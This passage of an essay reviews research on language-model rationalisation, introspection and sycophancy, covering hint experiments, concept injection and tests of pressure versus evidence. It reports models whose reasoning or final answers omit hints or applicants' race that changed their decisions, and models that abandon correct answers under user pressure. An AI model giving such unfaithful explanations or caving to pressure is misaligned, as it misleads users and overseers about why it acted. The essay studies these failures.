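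The post's evidence comes from R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took reasoning in which the model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the suggestion and let the model continue 100 times. In general, the more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the wrong answer. To illustrate, they describe a model that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time with no copied sentences and 30% of the time with eight.

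So the text contributed to the answer and was not just a justification for one the model had already settled on. But the gradual rise is weak evidence that the hint kept influencing the reasoning at every step. The researchers had selected reasoning that ended in the wrong answer, so we would expect longer extracts to lead there more often even without a hint. Better evidence is that hinted reasoning contained fewer words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", perhaps because the hint made the model less inclined to question itself.

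Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning. They replaced the reasoning with three dots in responses where the model had followed a hint without mentioning it. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. The other answers stayed the same, which is the result expected of a rationaliser under Test A.

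A person can rationalise in either way. The manager might decide on the rejection first and then look for errors in the work sample, or her dislike might make every line of the file seem a little worse as she reads it.

### How often models admit to a hint

Hint experiments on written reasoning go back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues. According to *Inference-Time-Compute*, a research note that builds on their work, models often argued for the answer a hint had suggested without mentioning the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

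In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on twelve open models and collected 10,276 changed answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference mainly to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same responses another way gave 82.6% overall, so small differences between such studies mean little.

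How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation in 79.4% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%. When the hint was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged it in only 35.5%.

Models omit the hint much more often from the final answer, which is usually the only part users read, than from the reasoning. By a rough count of keywords, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), describes models as following an expert's suggestion openly but consistency hints and stolen answer keys covertly.

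Zhou and colleagues have the most recent figures, from October 2026. They gave eleven leading models 1,708 questions together with a user's suggested answer. They also told each model to end by naming any information its answer depended on. These are some of their results:

| | Credited suggestions that changed the answer | Credited suggestions that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |
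| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

GPT-5 mini credited the user most often, but it did so almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference, so its statements were not very informative. Suggestions seldom changed these models' answers. Wrong ones did so on 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions.

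Some researchers think omissions of this kind prove less than they seem to. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any explanation in words has to compress what happened inside the model, so an explanation that leaves out a hint may only be incomplete. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes the similar point that nobody expects people to list every influence on a decision.

Zaman and Srivastava tested their idea by letting small models answer each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of sixteen responses mentioned it reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a hidden tag or a visual marker, extra responses hardly raised that chance. Even the highest figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that omits the hint nine times in ten still has an 81% chance of mentioning it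 at least once in sixteen responses (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a user normally sees only one.

Compression also cannot explain the results from Zhou and colleagues, whose models had a line reserved for the missing information but usually did not mention the user there. The researchers could largely train this habit away. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.49 at reporting whether a suggestion had changed its answer, where guessing gives 0.50. After training on corrected statements, it scored 0.86. Training it instead to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning left the score for its final answer at 0.50.

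### When following a hint is reasonable

A model that follows an expert's hint may just be treating it as evidence. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to Saturn being the right answer and 40% to Jupiter, and an expert choosing between the two is right nine times in ten. If the expert names Jupiter, the weights become 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for Jupiter and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for Saturn. The model should then assign Jupiter a probability of about 86% (0.36 / 0.42) and switch its answer.

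By Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition, this model is not rationalising, because its source is good evidence. The same applies to the reader who distrusts a study by ice cream manufacturers. But the model's explanation is still misleading if it leaves out the expert. A user who suggested Jupiter would take the answer as independent confirmation, though the model had only repeated the suggestion.

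Some results look like sensible deference. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 500 trivia questions. Without help, it usually got 121 of them wrong and 341 right. On the 121, it adopted the user's suggestion 93 times when the suggestion was correct and 58 times when it was wrong. On the 341, it adopted a wrong suggestion only 37 times. So it deferred mostly on questions it usually got wrong. The 37 cases are harder to defend, because the user had added "but I'm really not sure".

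The two studies that compared kinds of hint suggest different answers to whether models favour hints that are better evidence. Young found that the professor and the stolen answer key changed the most answers, and that moving the favoured option to first place changed the fewest, roughly as we would expect from a model that follows evidence. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that the models gave way most often to an answer attributed to themselves, which is poor evidence if no reasoning came with it. But their prompt also asked the models to explain their reasoning, so the models may have defended the answer because the user seemed to want a defence.

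Other cues are not evidence about the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open models by giving them information about the user's outlook, such as being liberal or conservative. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's politics may affect which answer the user would like, but they are no reason to think that resettlement is a good or bad policy.

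The researchers checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the user's politics. For all fifteen models, such decisions appeared less often when the model found the preference through a tool, such as a search of the user's messages, than when the preference was in the question. They also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference than when a summary spelled it out.

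Overall, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's side. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same position would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model did not take a side when given no cue. Even so, the user's politics may not have influenced many of the matching answers, and in those cases the model made no decision to side with the user that it could have reported.

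The résumé experiments are stronger evidence of rationalisation than most hint experiments. When an applicant's race changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions, the written reasons did not mention it. This cannot be excused as deference, because race is not evidence of competence.

### Human experiments repeated on models

If models reasoned towards favoured conclusions as people do, the manipulations that make people do so might also work on models. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating four earlier studies of political opinion with ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law and learned where the parties stood on it. Those who expected to have to justify their party allegiance moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law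 did not.

Pate and colleagues compared how people's and models' average support rose and fell across the versions of each study. They used a correlation that is 1 when the versions rank in the same order for people and models, and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate, only three were positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53. The models often declined to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies.

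The participants in these studies had party loyalties, but the models in the main experiment had no assigned identity, so they may have had no loyalty for a party cue to trigger. In one of the studies, the researchers gave some models demographic descriptions, and the human pattern still did not appear. But they also cite 2025 work in which models assigned a political identity did show human-like motivated reasoning.

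In two of the studies, participants and models also rated the arguments. People's opinions correlated closely with their ratings (0.79 and 0.90), and the correlation was lower for every model. The high correlations could arise because people rate arguments by whether they like the conclusion, or because they form their opinions from the arguments. In the main experiment, the models were asked for numbers without reasons, so it tests whether political cues change their opinions, not how they justify them.

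### A preference or only a pull

A hint towards Jupiter leads a model to answer Jupiter, a hint towards Saturn would lead it to answer Saturn, and the effect disappears without the hint. The manager, by contrast, disliked the candidate before she opened the file, and her dislike would also affect whether she sat next to the candidate at a conference. On this view, a model that follows a hint has no preference and so can't rationalise. It is more like the shoppers who took the right-hand stockings and then praised the knitting.

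Other pulls are more stable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on ordinary questions without hints. Some models answered yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to the same question with X and Y reversed, giving a coherent argument each time. A model with a general pull towards "yes" has it in every conversation, as the manager has her dislike whichever file she reads. The pull is not evidence about which is bigger, so it can be a distorting factor.

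Rationalisation also doesn't seem to require a preference in the ordinary sense. Mitchell, the student who loathes Kant's style, has nothing to gain, but his loathing affects which arguments he chooses and lowers his standards for them. If something in a model has the same effect, it would be odd to refuse to call the result rationalisation only because the model may not feel or want anything.

A model pulled towards an answer is rationalising only if the pull also affects which reasons it finds or accepts. In the loan decisions from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, for example, the model gave the same debt ratio different weight depending on the applicant's religion. A model that picks the first option when it has no idea, and then describes that option's merits, has shown no such change and is probably confabulating.

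Schwitzgebel and Ellis also require that a rationaliser sincerely accept her justification. With a model, we could look at whether it relies on the justification later, as Dana relied on her excuse for keeping the $20 when she judged Julio. Suppose a model is given a hint and defends the answer "Saturn" by claiming that Saturn turns faster than Jupiter. If it relies on that claim when the user next asks about the planets' shapes, it is treating its excuse as true. The hint experiments can't show this, because the researchers stop after one answer.

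## Whether a model can examine its own states

A user could also ask the model whether the hint towards Jupiter had changed its answer. The reply is informative only if it depends on what happened inside the model. If the model would write "no, I compared the rotation periods" whether or not the hint had changed its answer, it is confabulating, even if the reply is sometimes true. To test such replies, researchers need to know what the model's internal activity contains and check whether the replies change with it.

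### Four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its own state introspective. A description can fail any one of them while meeting the others:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true. Imagine a model that reports a river whenever researchers plant the concept of an ocean in its activity, and sand whenever they plant dust. Its reports depend on its state, but they are wrong.
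- **Grounding.** The description must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but only because its training included that fact.
- **Internality.** The dependence must not run through text the model has already written. A model may correctly conclude that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules because its earlier replies look odd, but anyone reading the conversation could do the same.
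- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register the state as its own before it reports it. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the push then supplies "love". The sentence is true, but the model recognised nothing before it produced the word.

### Planting a concept

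Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its internal activity just before it replies. Subtract the average activity for other words. The remaining list of numbers represents dust.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can plant "thoughts" in its activity and will do so in some trials. Ask whether it notices one.
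3. While the model processes the question and replies, add the numbers for dust to its activity at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength. The question is the same as in trials where nothing is planted.

A reply counted as a success if it made sense, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, the model could have inferred the answer from reading the concept in its own text.

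Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Models that had only learned to predict text gave so many false alarms that their correct detections meant nothing. All the Claude models in the experiment are now out of date.

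In one failure, Opus 4.1 replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The planted concept clearly affected the reply, but the model denied detecting it.

The injection did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that it did not simply make the model say yes to everything. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to notice a thought just to have an excuse to talk about it. In this version, the model could talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, and the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

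The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept. Successful replies also included claims that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt like an intrusion. The experiment supports only the claim that the model detected and named the concept, and the other details in its replies may be confabulation.

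### What an outside reader could work out

Concept injection rules out inference from the prompt, because the text does not reveal which concept the researchers planted. In other experiments, researchers need to check for privileged access, meaning that a model can learn something about itself better than an outsider could. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a strict standard that the model's method must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

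They applied it to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each next word. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had asked models to write something and then estimate their own temperature. One model correctly estimated that its temperature was high, citing its "somewhat whimsical opening clause". The estimate fails the internality condition because the model inferred it from its own text.

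*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* reports that models' estimates of their own temperature setting were no more accurate than guessing, and that another model could estimate it just as well. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain that this was because a model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence on request and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting.

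Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found better evidence of privileged access. They asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given, such as the second letter of the word they would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should reply "u". They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on those same examples, then tested both on new kinds of question.

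Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Further training that included no questions about itself then changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

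Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reports its second letter. If so, the model predicts its answer by producing it internally, without examining why it would give that answer. This would also explain why models could not predict features of long answers, such as the tone of a film review, since they could not work out a whole review before replying.

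Llama was no better than another model at predicting its own behaviour on the question closest to rationalisation. Binder and colleagues trained it to predict whether it would change an answer under pressure, for example when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same information about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

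Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without any special training. A model's preference between two sentences, *S*₁ and *S*₂, shows directly in the probabilities it gives them:

log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

The researchers asked the model which sentence was better English and compared its answer with this number. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. The experiment found no such advantage, and the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, also found no advantage.

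The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does mainly because GPT-4o is a very different model. A model much more similar to Llama might have done almost as well, but Binder and colleagues did not test one. They also trained their models for the task, so the ability may not exist without that training.

### The case against introspection

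*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that two well-known kinds of experiment do not establish that language models can introspect. In the first, researchers calculate a label from a model's internal activity, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Li Ji-An and colleagues did this with sentences about good and bad conduct, and took the models' success as a sign that the models could monitor their own activity.

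Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict some of these labels as well as the model did, using only the representations of the input words before the model processed them. For another set of labels, they removed the link between the label and the sentence's meaning. The model then did little better than always choosing the more common label.

The result was similar for labels based on conflicts between a model's training and a text it had just read, such as one that places France's capital in Rome. In one test, Gemma 3 27B predicted the label correctly 48% of the time, while a classifier that received only the two names, "France" and "Rome" in this example, was right 57% of the time. So the models did not need privileged access to succeed in either experiment.

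The second kind is concept injection. In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activity" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected no concept and instead began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections much as Claude had, but they also often reported an injection when given only the obsession prompt. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

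*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models can detect a disturbance without being able to identify it, and that they often just guess a common word. Some of Lindsey's results fit this. When the injected pattern was random, Opus 4.1 noticed it in 9 of 100 trials and named apparently arbitrary things, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania". But the 20% success rate counts only replies that named the right concept, so detection alone cannot explain it.

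The test with the obsession prompt is hard to interpret because the prompt also changes the model's internal activity. A model that monitored this activity might notice the obsession without knowing where it came from, just as a person can notice a tune in her head and not know whether she heard it that morning. Singh and colleagues accept that a model with genuine self-monitoring could get the source wrong. They also couldn't plant concepts in Claude, because outsiders have no access to its internal activity. They conclude only that the existing evidence is insufficient to show that models can introspect.

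Their more basic objection is that an accurate report does not show how the model produced it. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the model passed a threshold might be very reliable, but it would be no more introspective than a thermostat. They would be more impressed if the same internal signal responded to many kinds of abnormality and the model also used it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence in its answers.

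### How the reports arise

Zou, Sun and colleagues reply to part of this critique in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), which traces how three small open models produce their reports. They showed each model ten labelled words and planted a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first word of each answer, so the model had no earlier answer text to consult. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

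| | Named the right position | Answered "none" when nothing was planted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the choice of labels greatly affected the results. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 4 of the 30 trials where nothing had been planted.

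The study then examined attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. In each model, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" affected which position it named. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a trial without an injection, the models reported far fewer changes, even when the router heads still carried the location. The researchers also gave the gate heads their values from an injection at one position and the router heads their values from an injection at another. The models then named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

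Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, since the models did not translate the location directly into an answer. They also reject the idea that a model must be either detecting an anomaly or introspecting. By Lindsey's criteria, noticing an internal anomaly is introspection if the report depends on it in the right way. This part of the dispute is mostly about what "introspection" means. But a two-stage mechanism could still be just a more complex thermostat.

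The researchers also argue that the models do not respond to just any disturbance. Injecting random patterns of the same size led to no more reports than injecting nothing. But the comparison favoured the concepts, because the researchers had chosen the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, then kept the 300 words that the models located most accurately.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that a larger model could locate meaningless patterns. When asked which of nine sentences they had disturbed, OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time. Half of the disturbances were concepts and half were random patterns, so even if the model located every concept, it must have located at least 79% of the random patterns. Unlike Zou and colleagues, they did not let the model answer "none", which may partly explain the difference in results.

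Rubin and colleagues also trained a probe to find the disturbed sentence. It was right 37% of the time in an untrained network, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were still no better than chance. A disturbance therefore leaves an obvious trace, and the model may learn to report which sentence was disturbed without being able to inspect its activity more generally.

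A model can also fail to report a state that affects it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain state that changed a model's behaviour. The state was still detectable where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. But none of the methods led the model to report pain more often than in matched control trials, with one small exception (2.2 percentage points).

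### From planted states to reasons

An injected concept is foreign to the conversation, whereas a bias is part of how a model normally works. If training has made a screening model favour certain names, that preference may affect every application, and there will be no unusual state for the model to detect. A model could therefore become very good at detecting injected concepts and still detect none of its biases.

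A model also needs to detect whether a state affected its decision, not just that the state is present. For example, it might correctly report that its activity represents an applicant's religion but fail to detect whether this affected its decision.

One of Lindsey's other experiments comes a little closer to testing that kind of knowledge. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. If the researchers also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. So its claim about its intention depended on an earlier internal state, which researchers could change to fool it. But the experiment concerns whether the model meant to write a word, not why it wrote it.

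The best evidence on whether models can report the reasons for their choices comes from Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, whose study Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose items such as flats and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person had their own random weights for five features, and the training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The models then reported the weights in separate conversations. The correlation between the reported weights and those that explained the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, and training on accurate reports raised it to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

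Like the people who chose between rental homes, these models could report roughly how much weight they gave each feature. They may have learned facts about their preferences without observing their decisions as they made them. Such a report could be enough for an employer who wants to know how much weight a screening model usually gives to experience, but it would not explain why the model rejected a particular candidate.

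Even a perfect report of this kind would be only part of deep reflection, because a model could describe its bias accurately and keep acting on it. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* proposes that a model's reports about itself should also influence its behaviour. If developers train a model to say that it ignores users' suggestions when it makes a diagnosis, it should then follow those suggestions less often.

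Models show little sign of being able to deliberately adjust a hidden state. Aoki and colleagues had four models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times while trying to raise a score based on their internal activity, without being told what the score measured. Any effects were small and varied between models and tasks. However, a model does not need this kind of control to change its mind for a good reason.

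Deep reflection may not need introspection. Suppose a model rereads two of its loan decisions and sees that it weighed the same debt ratio differently. It learned this from its own text, so the discovery fails the internality condition for introspection. But if the model then looks for a relevant difference between the cases, finds none and corrects one of the decisions, it has still examined its grounds and acted on what it found.

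## Revising a view and merely giving way

A model may change a loan decision because it finds no relevant difference between two applicants, or because the user sounded annoyed. In the first case, it has revised its view for a reason. Flatterers also revise their views, probably more often than anyone else, so willingness to revise isn't enough to show deep reflection, though people often treat it as the best sign.

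A better sign is responsiveness to reasons, which means changing one's view for good arguments and keeping it against bad ones. Stubborn people, who keep their views whatever anyone tells them, lack it, as do sycophantic people, who agree with others to please them. Researchers also call a language model sycophantic if it goes along with users too readily, whether or not it aims to please them.

### Counting good and bad arguments

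Suppose three people each face 20 good arguments against their views and 20 bad ones.

| | Revises for good arguments | Revises for bad arguments | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 14 of 20 (0.70) | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 0.60 |
| Ben | 1 of 20 (0.05) | 1 of 20 (0.05) | 0 |
| Cleo | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 15 of 20 (0.75) | 0.05 |

Only Ada shows responsiveness to reasons. Cleo accepts more good arguments than Ada, so she would come first in a test that used only good arguments, while Ben would come first in a test that used only bad ones. Cleo's difference of 0.05 comes from a single argument and could easily be due to chance.

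The measure assumes that a person holds the same view before hearing each argument. If Ada changes her mind after the third argument, the fourth no longer opposes her view. Researchers can restart a model 40 times from the same point, but to test people they need many separate views or many similar people. The measure also ignores changes in confidence. Ada may have been right to keep her view after hearing six of the good arguments, because a good argument can lower someone's confidence in a view without outweighing their other reasons for holding it.

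Above all, the measure assumes that someone can sort good arguments from bad. If that person calls an argument good whenever she likes its conclusion, a respondent who shares her prejudices will score well. Checking whether the new answer is true does not fully solve this. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, point out that credible evidence can support a wrong answer and an unsupported guess can be right. They would judge a revision by the support available at the time.

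Sorting arguments by quality is easiest when they differ a lot. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had two language models compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. The models chose the higher-rated argument 93% and 95% of the time when the ratings were far apart, but only 55% and 57% of the time when they were close. These figures exclude pairs on which a model called a tie or changed its choice when the arguments swapped places.

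Models do worse in some other tests. Pate and colleagues showed models political arguments that earlier researchers had classed as strong or weak, and most of the models' ratings did not consistently follow that classification.

### Professing openness and showing it

In the 1980s the psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced the term "actively open-minded thinking" for a disposition close to responsiveness. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire. One item asks people how far they agree that everyone should weigh evidence against their own beliefs. Another, which is scored in reverse, asks whether it is weak to change one's mind.

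Stanovich and Toplak (2023) report in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* that people who score high on actively open-minded thinking do better on many reasoning problems, including the Wason selection task and puzzles like the Linda problem, often even after researchers control for cognitive ability. High scorers are also less superstitious (correlations of −0.38 to −0.59 in later studies) and, though less consistently, less inclined to believe conspiracy theories (−0.07 to −0.48). In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) tested several traits, including perseverance and enjoyment of thinking, and found that only actively open-minded thinking predicted how well people estimated uncertain quantities.

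But the scores do not predict whether people avoid myside bias, the tendency to produce and judge evidence in favour of one's own side. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, since the concept almost means avoiding that bias. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports that people with higher scores showed more myside bias, although the correlation fell to 0.05 and was not significant once the researchers controlled for political party.

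The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, because a statement about revising "beliefs" does not specify which ones. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that a secular person may think of, say, which supermarket has the better deli counter, while a religious person thinks of God. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief shrank from −0.42 to −0.20. The manager from the hiring example could sincerely agree that people should revise their beliefs without thinking of her belief about the candidate's region.

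In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people on opposite sides of debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit to write reasons for their own position and for the opposing one. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing which side the writers were on. A writer passed if opponents agreed with her reasons for their position at least as much as with reasons written by people on their own side.

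Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. People who passed were also less likely to consider their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. Claiming to be open-minded is not enough to pass this test. But the test measures understanding rather than willingness to revise a view, since a good barrister can state the other side's case without considering whether to accept it.

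### Evidence and pressure in language models

Researchers can measure both kinds of revision in models by giving them evidence in some conversations and only pressure in others. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open models and four sets of questions in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If its first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right one. The last column below subtracts the revision rate under pressure from the rate with evidence, as in Ada's case.

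| | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer given evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −0.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 0.37 |

Only Qwen3 comes close to Ada. The comparison may make all four models look better than they are, because they faced pressure on some questions and evidence on others. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models give way more easily when their original answer was wrong, perhaps because they are less confident in it. Some of the corrections in the table might therefore have happened without good evidence.

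Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, it gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to correct mistakes worked better, though it did not improve both together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

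Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in more capable models. They gave each model suggested answers, half of which were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it adopted the same suggestions only 27% of the time when they came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

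Opus 5 therefore resembles Ben and Sonnet 5 resembles Cleo, although both gave the reliable source some extra weight. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus 5, since a model with good reason to trust its own answer might sensibly keep it when a source names a different one without giving an argument.

The researchers also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answer about equally in both cases. This suggests that models agree because they give the user's claim too much weight as information, not to please the user. However, the researchers also told the models in both cases that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have removed any incentive to please. Training on human approval could also leave models with a habit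 of agreeing that continues even when the user won't see the answer.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on prompts in which pressure and evidence conflict. The model has learned one answer, the user insists on a second, and a passage in the prompt supports a third. One unmodified model gave the passage's answer 44.0% of the time and the user's 22.5%. The researchers then had the model identify which words were pressure and which were evidence, and adjusted its internal processing to give the pressure less influence and the evidence more. After this change, it gave the passage's answer 58.2% of the time and the user's 5.5%.

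This result shows that making a model less sycophantic doesn't have to make it more stubborn. But He and colleagues altered the passages to support false answers, and they count a model as stubborn if it sticks to the true answer. Their test measures whether a model follows the text it receives, and a responsive reasoner shouldn't always do that.

### When judgement and action respond differently

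In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) wrote four versions of each of 36 scenarios, with or without relevant evidence and with or without pressure from someone such as a manager or customer. They scored each effect from −1 to 1, with positive scores meaning that answers moved in the direction the evidence or pressure favoured. When Qwen3-8B said whether it supported a claim, evidence had an effect of 0.35 and pressure 0.12. When it recommended what to do, evidence had almost no effect (−0.04) and pressure had an effect of 0.18.

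A model that accepts the evidence but recommends what the manager wants has not acted on its revised view. This finding is fragile, though, because evidence affected the recommended action more than pressure did in another set of runs with the same model. Guo and Cui also found that differences between models changed when they used the same sampling settings for every model.

Telling Gemma 3 12B to resist pressure made its probability estimates follow the pressure less, by 9.0 points out of 100, but increased the total amount they moved under pressure by 6.7 points. Some estimates now moved in the opposite direction. A person or model that disagrees just because someone is pushing is no more responsive to reasons than one that gives in.

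### The quality and style of arguments

Most of these experiments compare some support with none, and few compare good arguments with bad ones. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) comes closer by varying how much reasoning a user's objection contains. Models gave way more often when the objection contained more reasoning, even if the reasoning was flawed. But they gave way to a casual, confident objection 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a fully reasoned one.

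*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports something similar for models that process images as well as text. They adopted a wrong answer 57.9% of the time when it was simply stated, 45.1% when it came with an appeal to authority, and 39.8% when it came with an appeal to what most people think. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested instead favoured claims with apparent support. Those models were more capable, and the claims were worded differently, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. A model may also take a bare statement as part of the question.

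In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), three models of differing ability argued with other models, and the quality of their arguments mattered more when the other model already had an opinion. When it had none, the best persuader succeeded only 6.3 percentage points more often than the worst. A model that easily changes its answer on a question it has no view about is therefore not necessarily sycophantic in general.

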